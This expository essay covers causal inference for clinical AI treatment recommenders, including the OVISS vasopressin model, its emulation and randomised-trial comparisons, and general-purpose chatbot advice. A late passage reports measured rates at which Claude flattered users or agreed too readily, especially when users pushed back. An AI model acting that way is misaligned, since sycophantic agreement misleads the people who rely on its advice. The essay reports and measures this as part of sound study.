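If doctors have useful unrecorded information, a model can do worse than they do even if its developers trained it on data from a perfect randomised trial. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) start from this observation in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*. A variation on the earlier severity example illustrates it.

As before, half of 1,000 patients are severe cases, doctors treat 80% of those and 20% of the mild ones, and the drug cuts mortality among severe cases from 40% to 30%. But now it raises mortality among mild cases from 10% to 16%. Severity is missing from the data. In a trial, mortality would be 23% with the drug and 25% without it, so a model would recommend the drug for everyone. But mortality under the doctors' decisions is 21.6%, so following the model would cause 14 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

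Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024) propose a remedy in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*. Doctors tell the system what they intend to do before it gives any advice, and the system uses the answer as another patient feature. To learn how useful the answer is, analysts combine the trial with ordinary records. The records show 27.2% mortality among the half of patients whom doctors treated and 16% among the others. If $m$ is the mortality that the treated half would have had without the drug, the trial's 25% mortality without the drug must be the average of $m$ and 16%, so $m$ is 34%. The same reasoning gives the mortality that the untreated half would have had with the drug.

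| The doctor intends to | Mortality with the drug | Mortality without it |
|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | 27.2% (records) | 34% (calculated) |
| Withhold it | 18.8% (calculated) | 16% (records) |

Here the best advice is to do whatever the doctor intended. For patients with other recorded features, the same calculation might favour the treatment that did better in the trial, or even the opposite of what the doctor intended. Stensrud and colleagues prove that the best rule that takes doctors' intentions into account does at least as well on average as the doctors alone and as the best rule that ignores their intentions. This holds even if the records have hidden confounding, provided the trial and the records cover the same population and "the drug" refers to the same treatment in both. A rule estimated from limited data can still do worse than the best one.

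Stensrud and colleagues show that if exchangeability holds, the doctor's intention adds nothing to the recorded features. A developer who assumes no hidden confounding therefore can't also reassure a hospital that its doctors will catch the model's mistakes using what they have always seen at the bedside. If that information matters to patients and influenced past treatment, the assumption was false.

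Doctors may also answer differently once they know that an algorithm uses their intentions, and the guarantee then no longer holds. Laurendeau and colleagues add that when decisions are repeated, a doctor whom the algorithm keeps overruling has little reason to think the question through. They propose letting the doctor decide until switching to the algorithm becomes worthwhile, which happens at a different time for each patient. Doctors don't have to be asked for their intentions after the switch, but learning when to switch still requires records of what doctors chose or would have chosen. A trial of back pain treatment with 630 patients did not record the physicians' own recommendations, so Laurendeau and colleagues consider adding data on 1,000 patients treated at their physicians' discretion.

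*Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. It also covers the reverse case, in which a person uses the algorithm's choice as one input to their own.

### When beds are scarce

Shortages violate the no-interference condition, which Gutman and colleagues also require for recommenders. Suppose a model picks out 100 ward patients a year whose mortality would fall from 30% to 20% in intensive care. Moving them should save 10 lives. But the unit is full, so each of them takes a bed from a sicker patient, whose mortality rises from 35% to 50%. That causes 15 additional deaths, a net increase of 5 deaths a year.

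The estimate of 10 lives could be right for each patient considered alone, but it goes wrong because it describes a policy the hospital cannot carry out. If the developers consider only policies that fit the number of beds, $P(\pi(X)=1) \le c$, then each extra admission means refusing another patient. The calculation then includes the patients who lose their beds, and the result is a loss of 5 lives. Such a limit works for beds or donor organs, which a hospital can count. It works less well for staff, because a nurse who looks after six patients instead of four still provides "nursing care", but a different version of it.

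A trial can also be misleading here. If researchers randomise patients within one hospital to be treated with or without the model's advice, patients in the advice group may take beds from the comparison group. Deaths in the comparison group then rise, and the model looks better than it is. Randomising whole hospitals avoids this if they do not share beds.

### Records made after the model arrives

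Once a hospital uses a model, its new records show care that the model influenced. A harmful model can then look accurate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a feature that marks them as high-risk. When doctors treat everybody, 40% of these patients and 10% of the others die, as the model predicts. After seeing the predictions, doctors decide that treating the high-risk group is futile and stop, and mortality in that group rises to 70%.

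Sixty more patients die, yet the model's AUC, a common measure of performance, rises from 0.68 to 0.78. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. It rises because more of the deaths now occur in the group the model labelled high-risk. The predicted 40% is too low for that group, but if the developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts 70%, which is correct for as long as doctors keep withholding treatment.

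A helpful model can look useless for the opposite reason. If doctors had responded to the same warnings with closer care and cut mortality in the high-risk group to 10%, they would have saved 60 lives, but the AUC would have fallen to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

The estimated gain over current practice, $V(\pi) - E[Y]$, can also mislead. As doctors follow the model more closely, current practice approaches the model's policy and the difference shrinks toward zero, however good or bad the policy is. In the example, the later records would show 220 deaths per 1,000 under both, and only the older records would show that the rate used to be 160. A comparison with the older records may itself be biased, because patients and other treatments may have changed in the meantime.

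The later records are also poor training data for the next version. If doctors give a recommended drug to 980 of 1,000 patients, the records show what happens without it for only 20.

Hospitals can limit the damage by planning before they install the model. They can log every recommendation, whether the doctor saw it, and what the doctor intended to do beforehand. They can also randomly choose some doctors to work without the advice while the model runs silently in the background, which Wang and Baiocchi note makes it possible to record what it would have recommended to them. The doctors chosen should be ones who have never had the advice. Taking it away from experienced users measures what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect, the difference between deciding without the tool after relying on it and deciding without ever having had it. If doctors have lost the habit of judging for themselves,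 their unaided decisions no longer show what practice was like before the tool.

### Moving to another hospital

*Transporting* defines transportability as whether a study's estimates apply to a population partly or completely separate from the one it sampled. For a policy, the simplest calculation reweights the old results to the new hospital's patients:

$$V_{\text{new}}(\pi) = \sum_x E_{\text{old}}[Y^{\pi(x)} \mid X=x]\,P_{\text{new}}(X=x)$$

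This works if patients with the same recorded features would respond the same way at both hospitals, and if the old hospital also had every kind of patient found at the new one. Korf, Hunink and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision-analytical models as causal models* that results can be biased if the two populations differ in characteristics that alter the treatment's effect.

For example, giving everyone the drug that helps severe cases and harms mild ones lowers mortality by 2 percentage points where half the cases are severe, but raises it from 16% to 18.8% at a hospital where only a fifth are. Reweighting would reveal this if the data included severity. If severity is missing, the two hospitals' patients can look identical in the records. This can happen even if the original study was a flawless randomised trial, because randomisation removes confounding but doesn't make one hospital's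 patients resemble another's.

Even if the policy value transfers, the gain may not, because doctors at the new hospital may already do what the model recommends.

Studies of sepsis prediction show how different two hospitals can be. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges* (2022) examined moving an early-warning score between hospitals on two continents. Septic shock, the most dangerous form, affected 31.3% of the sepsis patients at one and 23.3% at the other, and the time until shock also differed. In *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models*, a model trained on a public American database had an AUC of 0.86 at another hospital. The same kind of model reached 0.92 when trained on that hospital's own patients and 0.93 when trained on both sets of records.

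These models predict who will develop sepsis and do not recommend treatment, so they are much safer to move to a new hospital. The hospital can see who falls ill and measure the loss of accuracy directly. Nobody can check a treatment policy that way. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, warns that evaluations of sepsis policies may not hold in other settings or after practice changes, and advises reading most of the algorithms' output as hypotheses, not prescriptions.

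The Beijing test of Pei's sepsis policy shows how little testing a policy in a new setting can establish. The team simplified the treatments and blended in the local doctors' habits, so even a clear advantage would have been evidence for a different policy from the one the model originally learned.

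## Do recommendations supported by observational data hold up in randomised trials?

Researchers seldom run a randomised trial on the same question a treatment recommender was built to answer. They have come close with the timing of vasopressin in septic shock, which one team studied with reinforcement learning, another by emulating a target trial, and a third in a randomised trial. Both observational studies favoured giving the drug early, but the randomised trial found no survival benefit.

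Doctors usually treat the low blood pressure of septic shock with norepinephrine first. Vasopressin, a hormone that also narrows the blood vessels, is the usual second drug. Guidelines suggest adding it when norepinephrine is not working well enough, and *ABC'S of AI*, a clinicians' guide to interpreting AI studies, notes that some doctors do so once the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Patients at the same dose may therefore get vasopressin in one hospital and not in another, which is the kind of variation an observational study needs.

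### The OVISS model

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) described a model called OVISS, after the study's acronym. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, all already on norepinephrine. Every hour for up to five days, the model chose whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, an organ failure score and the norepinephrine dose.

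The team set aside another 628 California patients for testing and added 10,217 from 227 other American hospitals, bringing the total to 14,453. At the outside hospitals, the model recommended vasopressin far more often than the doctors used it. The last three rows show medians when the drug was started.

| | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose | 0.37 | 0.20 |
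| Hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Organ failure score (0 to 24, higher is worse) | 9 | 7 |

Patients were less likely to die in hospital when their care matched the model's advice (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If this association were entirely causal, following the advice would cut mortality from 40% to about 35%, a very large gain for a change in the timing of one drug.

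Kalimouttou and colleagues wrote that following the rule was "associated with" lower mortality and that randomised trials would be needed before bedside use. The specialist press was less careful. CHEST Physician, for example, ran the headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*. *ABC’S of AI* considered the benefit larger than earlier trials suggested and advised caution. Those trials, when pooled, gave a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04).

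### What does the odds ratio estimate?

OVISS followed TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for prediction models, and its article doesn't set out a target trial. That makes the odds ratio difficult to interpret. The analysts compared the doctor's action with the model's advice hour by hour. If the model advised starting vasopressin in the fourth hour and the doctor waited until the ninth, the patient's care matched the advice for the first three hours but not in the fourth. Much of the agreement therefore came from hours in which the model didn't advise starting the drug and the doctor didn't start it.

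No trial could randomise patients to an hour of care that matches the rule. A trial could compare hospitals that follow the rule with hospitals that do not, but the odds ratio does not estimate that difference. Kalimouttou's team estimated policy value separately, using the weighting method, and found an advantage of 31 points over the doctors (15 to 52). These points are on the reward scale, which combines deaths with laboratory results, so they cannot be converted into lives saved. Among the 628 California test patients, the advantage was 15 points (−48 to 129).

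The reward may also partly explain why the model favours vasopressin. Vasopressin reduces the amount of norepinephrine a patient needs. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, a review, reports that two large trials confirmed this effect but did not find lower overall mortality. A model rewarded for lowering the norepinephrine dose could learn to give vasopressin even if the drug saved no lives. This is an inference from the study's design, but it is consistent with one of the study's own checks. When the team weighted every part of the reward equally, the association with mortality was no longer statistically significant.

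### How much hidden confounding would it take?

The records did not include the source of the infection, the microbe that caused it, or how soon doctors dealt with the source, for example by draining an abscess. All of these can affect survival and may also influence how doctors use vasopressors.

Kalimouttou and colleagues gave an E-value of 1.46. Because death was common among these patients, the odds ratio first has to be converted to an approximate risk ratio by taking its square root. The E-value formula then applies to the inverse of that ratio:

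$$\sqrt{0.81} = 0.90, \qquad \frac{1}{0.90} = 1.11, \qquad 1.11 + \sqrt{1.11 \times 0.11} = 1.46$$

The same calculation for 0.91, the end of the confidence interval closer to no effect, gives about 1.27. A hidden factor that was about 1.27 times as common when care matched the rule, and equally strongly linked to survival, would be enough to make the interval include no effect.

The article describes the confounder of concern as one that increases both adherence to the rule and mortality. This is backwards, because such a factor would make the rule look worse than it is. A false benefit would require a factor associated with both adherence and fewer deaths. Attentive care is an obvious candidate, since a team that adds vasopressin promptly may also give antibiotics promptly and call the surgeon sooner. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest that early vasopressin may reflect greater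 vigilance and more aggressive monitoring.

Differences between hospitals could have a similar effect. The largest outside dataset came from 18 Pennsylvania hospitals. When the team added hospital and intensive-care unit characteristics to its analysis of these data, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. The team describes this as consistent with the main result. The estimate is in the same direction, but because the interval includes 1, it would not establish a benefit on its own.

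### Two negative controls that could not do the job

The team also ran two falsification tests, and both appeared reassuring. One used a negative outcome, whether a patient died in an odd- or even-numbered hour. Agreement with the model was not significantly associated with that outcome (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44).

But neither severe illness nor good nursing makes a patient more likely to die in an odd hour, so the test would probably have shown no association even if confounding was strong. It might detect an error in how the analysts handled time, but not a missing confounder.

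The negative exposure was a rule of starting vasopressin for everyone two hours after the onset of shock. Following it had no significant association with mortality (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30), which shows that the method doesn't make every rule look good. But early vasopressin is a poor negative control, because OVISS suggests that it is beneficial. If starting early helped most patients, we would expect this rule to show some benefit too.

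The result is more useful as a comparison between the model and a simple rule. Only the two-hour rule was a serious alternative to a model that treats 87% of patients. The other simple rules waited until a patient was much sicker, for example until the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7, and following them was associated with higher mortality than the doctors' own practice. The two-hour rule's poor result leaves two main explanations for the model's odds ratio. Either the model is good at choosing when to treat each patient, or something other than the drug accounts for the association.

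### Few patients got what the model advised

Doctors and the model both started vasopressin at some point in 2,362 patients, but they chose the same hour in only 338 of them (14%). If all of these patients came from the outside hospitals, simple subtraction shows how little of the data followed the model throughout:

| | Doctors started vasopressin | Doctors never started it |
|---|---|---|
| Model advised starting | 2,362, of whom 338 in the same hour | 6,522 |
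| Model never advised starting | 824 | 509 |

Only 847 patients (338 + 509), about 8%, received treatment that matched the model from beginning to end. An importance-weighted estimate of what would happen if doctors always followed the model would depend entirely on these patients, and the main article does not report their effective sample size.

The model would change treatment most for the 6,522 patients in the top right, and any estimate of how they would have done on vasopressin depends heavily on exchangeability.

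Kalimouttou's team found a similar result when they restricted the analysis to patients who received the drug the model recommended. As they intended, this excluded patients whose doctors had strong unrecorded reasons for avoiding vasopressin, but it also excluded the patients about whom the model and the doctors disagreed most.

### The hour and the discount factor

The readings for each hour were averages, so an auditor would need the original timestamps to rule out the binning errors described earlier.

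With two-hour time steps, the association with mortality was no longer statistically significant. It also weakened when the team lowered the discount factor, which sets the weight given to later rewards relative to immediate ones. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.95 gave an odds ratio of 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11.

None of these checks proves that the benefit was false. A result can lose statistical significance because the analysis becomes less precise, and coarser time steps do discard information. But a doctor has no reason to trust the result from one-hour steps over the result from two-hour steps, so the narrow interval around 0.81 understates the uncertainty. Luo's team found that many sepsis models were just as sensitive to such choices.

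The model's advice was also incomplete as a treatment strategy because it specified when to start vasopressin but not how much to give or how to stop it. A hospital that followed the advice would have to write the rest of the protocol itself.

### The same drug in a target trial emulation

*Effect of Early Adjunctive Vasopressin Initiation for Septic Shock Patients* emulated a trial of starting vasopressin within six hours, using the records of 3,105 patients who developed septic shock within six hours of entering intensive care. The outcome was death in intensive care within 30 days.

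A six-hour window can create immortal time, but the investigators used the parametric g-formula, which can avoid it. Analysts fit models of how patients' readings and treatments change over time and of which patients die. They then use these models to simulate the whole group's outcomes under each strategy, starting everyone at the same moment. The method still requires the four causal conditions to hold and the models to be correct.

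Estimated mortality was 18.45% with early vasopressin and 19.34% without it, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. The relative risk was 0.95 (interval 0.93 to 0.98). The investigators concluded that early vasopressin had benefited patients, particularly when the norepinephrine dose was below 0.25.

This claim is much more modest than that of OVISS, and 0.95 is also the pooled result of the earlier trials. But the interval is surprisingly narrow. A trial that randomised 3,105 such patients in equal numbers, with the same mortality, would by a rough calculation give an interval from about 0.82 to 1.10, which is more than five times as wide on a logarithmic scale. Adjusting for features that predict death can make an estimate more precise, but probably not by that much. Most of the extra precision must come from the models' assumptions, such as how the drug's effect varies over time, and the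 interval doesn't account for the possibility that those assumptions are wrong.

The comparison group is unclear too. The abstract describes a comparison with usual care but gives results for a group with no vasopressin. These would be different trials, because 35% to 45% of patients in the records received vasopressin at some point, depending on the year. If "no vasopressin" means none in the first six hours, a protocol table would need to state what happened afterwards. The TARGET checklist includes this kind of detail.

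### The randomised trial

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) set out the design of the randomised trial, VASSPR, before its results were known. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated monthly between two policies. One recommended starting vasopressin when the dose of norepinephrine, or its equivalent in other drugs, reached 0.1, and the other set the threshold at 0.4. A random draw determined which policy each hospital began with.

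Each patient was assigned to the policy in force at their hospital when they started treatment for septic shock, even if the hospital switched the next day. Eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up therefore coincided. The hospitals changed their electronic order forms so that nurses could start the drug at the assigned threshold, but doctors could still choose otherwise. The trial therefore measured the effect of a hospital's policy rather than perfect adherence to it.

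The investigators published their results in *JAMA* in October 2026. Europa Press, in *Sepsis* (2026), reported that the trial included 3,959 adults and found no significant difference in 28-day survival. Other measures of recovery were also similar. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the early policy. Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before adding vasopressin.

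| | OVISS | Emulation | VASSPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Hours when care matched the model against hours when it did not | Vasopressin within 6 hours against usual care or none | Hospital policy of starting at a dose of 0.1 against 0.4 |
| Who decided | Doctors | Doctors | Random draw, then monthly switches |
| Patients | 10,217 in outside hospitals | 3,105 | 3,959 |
| Outcome | Death in hospital | Death in intensive care within 30 days | Death within 28 days |
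| Result | Odds ratio 0.81 (0.73–0.91) | Relative risk 0.95 (0.93–0.98) | No significant difference |

### Does VASSPR contradict the earlier estimates?

A finding of no significant difference can mean that a treatment has no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one. The confidence interval would distinguish these, but Europa Press reported neither the interval nor the mortality rates. The protocol allows a rough estimate of the interval's width.

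Peltan and colleagues originally expected to enrol 2,050 patients, which would have given the trial an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality of 5.4 percentage points, from 33.0% to 27.6%. They enrolled nearly twice as many. Since precision improves with the square root of the number of patients, the trial should have had an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 3.9 points, and its confidence interval should have extended just under 3 points on either side of the estimate.

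To compare this with OVISS, suppose the odds ratio of 0.81 applied in full to the patients whose treatment the policy could change. The protocol expected about 70% of patients to reach a dose of 0.1, and assumed that 40% of them would die under the later policy. Mortality in this group would fall to 35%, lowering mortality across all patients by about 3.5 points. An estimate of zero in VASSPR would narrowly exclude an effect that large, but an estimated benefit of one point would not.

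The emulation found a difference of 0.9 points, which is far too small for VASSPR to confirm or rule out. A trial would need more than 70,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it. VASSPR therefore gives a reason to doubt a benefit as large as the one OVISS suggested, but a very small benefit from earlier treatment remains possible.

The two policies may also not have differed enough in practice. The same doctors worked under both, and a doctor who had spent a month starting vasopressin early may have continued to do so. The protocol included plans to record how many patients received vasopressin and how high the doses of their other drugs rose beforehand, which would show how much treatment actually differed between the policies.

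### A dose threshold is not the OVISS rule

VASSPR tested two fixed thresholds, whereas the OVISS model also used the time since the onset of shock, the organ failure score and blood lactate. The model's median starting dose of 0.20 is between the trial's thresholds, but the middle half of its recommendations ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. The model would therefore start vasopressin earlier than VASSPR's early policy in some patients and later than the trial's late policy in others.

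A tailored rule could be useful even if treating everyone earlier has no effect on average. Suppose early treatment cuts mortality by 4 points in half the patients and raises it by 4 points in the rest. A trial of early against late treatment would show no difference in average mortality. A rule that identified the two groups perfectly would lower mortality by 2 points compared with treating everyone early or everyone late.

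The trial undermines the simple conclusion many readers would have drawn from the study, that doctors should start vasopressin sooner and at lower norepinephrine doses, but it does not refute the model. Anyone who still wants to use the model has to argue that its benefit comes from choosing the right patients and moments. The observational evidence for that is the same odds ratio that depended on the time step and the reward.

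Some randomised evidence also pointed towards early treatment. The VASST trial assigned 778 patients to norepinephrine with or without vasopressin. Overall survival did not differ significantly, but among patients with less severe shock, 26.5% of those given vasopressin died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of those given norepinephrine alone. Kalimouttou and colleagues cited this as support for their rule. However, they also gave a p-value of 0.10 for the difference in effect between the severity groups, so even though the trial was randomised, that difference could easily have been due to chance.

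### What happened with 32 other trials

Vasopressin is only one case. RCT-DUPLICATE, a project led by researchers in Boston, compared observational analyses with 32 drug trials. Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. They chose trials that American insurance records seemed able to imitate, and registered a protocol for each emulation before analysing it. They compared people starting one treatment with similar people starting another, matched on propensity scores.

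Across the 32 pairs, the correlation between the trial and database estimates was 0.82. Correlation measures whether larger effects in one set go with larger effects in the other. It could be perfect even if every database estimate exaggerated the benefit by the same amount, so Wang's team also used other measures of agreement. The last column shows the agreement expected if researchers repeated a trial under identical conditions. The first figure assumes that each trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and the second assumes that both trials are the same size.

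| Measure of agreement | RCT-DUPLICATE | Two identical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both results significant in the same direction, or neither significant | 75% | 68% |
| Second estimate within the first one's 95% confidence interval | 66% | 83% |
| Difference between the estimates no larger than chance would explain | 75% | 95% |

By the first measure, the database studies did as well as another trial might have. The other two measures show more disagreement than chance alone should produce. Agreement on statistical significance is a crude standard, since a large effect and a small one can both be significant.

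The correlation between emulated and trial results was 0.93 in the 16 emulations that copied their trials most closely, and 0.53 in the other 16. Wang's team made this division after seeing the results, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the rest. But the pattern makes sense, because some of the disagreement came from studying a different question, not from confounding. For example, researchers cannot easily use an insurance database to copy a trial in which everyone first takes the drug for a few weeks and those who tolerate it badly leave.

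The figure of 0.82 does not apply directly to a sepsis recommender. The project selected trials that suited its data, and people in insurance records mostly start long-term medicines for conditions that change slowly. Septic shock can change within the hour, and much of what a doctor responds to is never entered in billing records. Even for long-term medicines, success in one database does not guarantee success in another, as the British analyses of beta-blockers and digoxin showed.

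### An analysis finished before its trial

When researchers emulate a trial whose result is already known, they may keep adjusting the analysis until it gives the expected answer. They may do this without intending to cheat, because they can easily look harder for mistakes when a result seems wrong than when it seems right.

A Swedish team published its observational emulation of the REDUCE-AMI trial before the trial's results appeared. REDUCE-AMI tested whether long-term beta-blockers benefit patients whose hearts still pump normally after a heart attack. The team wrote a protocol to match the trial's and emulated it with data from the SWEDEHEART heart disease registry and other national records. *Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* estimated that beta-blockers would reduce the five-year risk of death or another heart attack by 0.8 percentage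 points. The confidence interval ran from a reduction of 4.5 points to an increase of 2.8.

The REDUCE-AMI results appeared in 2024. Over a median of 3.5 years, 7.9% of the patients assigned to beta-blockers died or had another heart attack, compared with 8.3% of those assigned to none. The hazard ratio was 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.16. Both studies found a small difference that could easily be due to chance.

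This was a fair test because confounding as strong as that affecting digoxin in the British records would have produced a large false effect in the observational analysis. But the interval was so wide that a trial result showing either a modest benefit or a modest harm would have counted as agreement. The match makes severe bias less likely for this decision, but it doesn't show that the registry can detect small effects.

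Differences in how doctors chose whom to treat may explain the contrast with Fan's heart failure study, which also concerned beta-blockers. These drugs had long been routine after a heart attack, so whether a patient with normal heart function received one may have depended a good deal on local habit. In heart failure, doctors may hesitate to give them to frail patients, which would make the treated group healthier, or start them as symptoms worsen, which would make it sicker. Neither study established these explanations. Still, a developer who wants to rely on the Swedish result has to show that doctors made the decision in question for similar reasons, not just that it involved the same drug.

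### Emulation or approximation?

Given these mixed results, Vart thinks the name "target trial emulation" overstates what the method can do and proposes "target trial approximation" instead. If the records lack a clear time zero and the doctor's reasons for choosing a treatment, an analysis can be laid out like a trial without having the features that make a trial reliable.

Defenders of the term "emulation" can reply that researchers using the framework need only follow the protocol as closely as the data allow, and that exchangeability is an explicit assumption. On this view, the term describes an attempt, and changing it would not improve the data.

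The vasopressin studies give some support to both sides. The emulation's abstract describes an "emulation of a hypothetical target trial" and then states that patients benefited, which is the kind of confidence that worries Vart. But the OVISS article did not use the term emulation, and CHEST Physician still presented the OVISS result as a reduction in mortality. A more cautious name might help some readers, but in both cases an explicit comparison group and a realistic confidence interval would have helped more.

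### Testing the recommendations themselves

RCT-DUPLICATE and the Swedish study compared the average effects of drugs, not their effects among the patients a model would pick out. Their successes are therefore stronger evidence for the data and the adjustment methods than for any particular recommendation.

Trials can provide better evidence if researchers record what a model would have recommended. Researchers might be able to do this retrospectively for VASSPR, because the trial used the hospitals' electronic records. They could run the OVISS model on each patient's readings up to the moment their norepinephrine dose first reached 0.1, when the policies begin to differ, and then compare the early and late policies separately among patients for whom the model recommended starting vasopressin and those for whom it recommended waiting. If the model correctly identifies who needs the drug early,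 the early policy should compare more favourably with the late one in the first group than in the second.

This comparison would be less precise than the main one. If the groups were equal in size, the confidence interval for the difference between their effects would be about twice as wide as the interval for the overall effect, or roughly 5.5 points on either side. VASSPR could probably detect the 8-point difference in the example above, but not a difference of 2 or 3 points. If the model advised an early start for most patients, the groups would be very unequal and the interval would be even wider.

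A new trial could test the model's advice directly. VASSPR already had order forms that specified the dose at which nurses should start vasopressin, and Europa Press reports that Intermountain Health, which runs the hospitals, is using the same infrastructure for further trials. The new trial could compare a hospital policy that keeps a fixed threshold with one that updates the instruction each hour from the model. Since both would use the same drug at the same dose, any difference in deaths would come from the model's choice of patients and timing, and from how readily doctors followed it.

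## Which conditions fail for a general-purpose AI advisor?

A trial of the OVISS model would involve one drug and patients whose readings a hospital records every hour. Much of the advice people now get from AI covers many subjects, and there is no record of what happened next. A general-purpose AI advisor is a system, such as a chatbot, that gives advice on many unrelated decisions and was not built for any particular one. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a random sample of a million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. In about 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those requests, 27% were about health and 26% about work.

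Suppose a 74-year-old asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and someone else asks the same chatbot whether to leave a job. Researchers have run a randomised experiment on each question, so it is possible to write a protocol for both decisions, but it is much harder to write one for the chatbot's advice about them.

### Two trials and a conversation

The statin trial, STREAM, enrolled people aged 70 or older who had several chronic conditions but no heart disease, and randomly assigned them to stop or continue statins (*Rationale and design of ‘discontinuing statins in multimorbid older adults’*). Campbell (2026) reported in *STREAM* that over two years, those who stopped averaged 96.5 weeks free of heart attack, stroke and death, against 98.5 weeks for those who continued. The investigators had decided beforehand to accept a loss of that size. But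 over the full follow-up, 12.7% of those who stopped had one of these events, compared with 9.2% of those who continued.

The nearest thing to a trial of the job question is *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), which used a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin to settle it. "Should I quit my job?" attracted 2,186 tosses. On important decisions like this one, about 56% of the people who answered the two-month survey had followed the coin, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Among people swayed by the coin, quitting considerably increased happiness six months later. Levitt warns that the participants were far from representative. Many also dropped out, with 22,511 usable tosses across all questions leading to only 8,159 completed surveys at six months.

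The last column of the table is an inference from the framework. It describes what an analyst would have if the same two requests came up in ordinary chatbot use.

| Component | STREAM | Levitt's coin toss | A chatbot in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 70 or older, on a statin for at least a year, no heart disease, at least two other chronic conditions | People who came to the website because they could not decide | Anyone who writes, judged on what they choose to mention |
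| Treatment strategies | Stop or continue | Make the change or keep things as they are for two months | Any reply, which the user may act on in any way |
| Assignment | Random | Random | The reply depends on what the user wrote, and the user decides what to do |
| Start of follow-up | Random assignment | The toss | No fixed moment |
| Outcome | Heart attack, stroke or death | Happiness on a scale of 1 to 10 | Usually unrecorded |
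| Causal contrast | Being told to stop against being told to continue | Heads against tails, and the effect of the change on people the coin swayed | Unclear until someone chooses a comparison |
| Analysis plan | Compare time free of events | Compare happiness after heads and tails | Depends on all of the above |

### Who is asking, and when do they decide?

Chatbot users are self-selected. The 74-year-old may be asking out of curiosity, because of aching legs, or because they stopped the tablets a week ago and want reassurance. A trial of stopping would exclude someone who had already stopped, but that person may never tell the chatbot. On Levitt's website, users who were nearly certain what they would do saw a message that they seemed to have already made up their minds, and they could leave before the coin toss. Most chatbot conversations include no such check.

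Time zero is just as unclear. Suppose the user asks about the statin on Monday, comes back on Thursday with blood test results, and stops the drug three weeks later after seeing a doctor. If analysts start follow-up at the last message, they repeat the immortal time error, because a user who had a stroke on Tuesday would never have sent Thursday's message. Starting at the first reply that recommends something would avoid this, but the protocol would then have to describe everything the chatbot writes afterwards as part of the treatment.

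### The strategy is a piece of text

Where a treatment recommender picks one of a few treatments, a chatbot turns whatever the user types into a passage of text, as Weisenthal (2025) points out in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, an essay that uses statins as its running example. For a single exchange, let $X$ be the user's true circumstances, $Q$ the question they type, $R$ the reply and $A$ what they then do. The chance that a person in circumstances $x$ ends up taking action $a$ is

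$$P(A=a \mid X=x) = \sum_{q,r} P(q \mid x)\,P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid r, q, x)$$

Only the middle term describes the chatbot. The first describes how people put their situation into words, and the last describes how they respond to what they read. The same chatbot can therefore help users who mention their heart attack and harm those who forget to. Weisenthal also cites evidence that a model's medical recommendations can depend on whether a clinician or an insurance agent asks the question, although the best treatment for the patient is the same.

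When a conversation runs to several exchanges, the user helps produce the advice. Anthropic found that Claude flattered users or agreed with them too readily in 9% of guidance conversations where the user did not push back, and in 18% where the user did. Someone determined to resign can argue until the chatbot agrees, and will then appear in the transcript as a person who was advised to resign and did so.

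*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) distinguishes several effects that a study of such conversations might estimate, including the effect of deploying one system instead of another, the effect of one message given everything that came before it, and the effect of a feature such as politeness. Randomly assigning people to two chatbots identifies the first effect but not the other two, because what is said later in a conversation depends on who the user is.

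Consistency is hard to satisfy when the treatment is defined as a message, because the same words can amount to different treatments. Fresh and Shin give the example of a chatbot telling a user that it understands their concern, which may seem sincere after a respectful exchange but sarcastic after several dismissive replies. In the statin example, "it may be reasonable to ask your doctor about stopping" could lead one user to phone their doctor and another to throw the tablets away that night.

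The chatbot also changes. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was excessively agreeable about half as often as Opus 4.6 in stress tests on relationship questions. If a company replaces one version with the other halfway through a study, the average result describes neither version. Researchers can avoid this by studying only one version, but their estimate then applies to a product that the company may soon withdraw.

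### Outcomes without a common scale

According to Anthropic, transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead, and they show little about what people did afterwards. In the statin example, researchers could get some of the missing information by asking users for permission to link their conversations to health records. In the job example, they would need to survey people months later, and those for whom things went well may be more likely to answer.

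Even complete outcomes would not add up to one policy value. If $V_d(\pi)$ is the chatbot's value for decision type $d$, an overall value needs weights:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_d w_d\,V_d(\pi)$$

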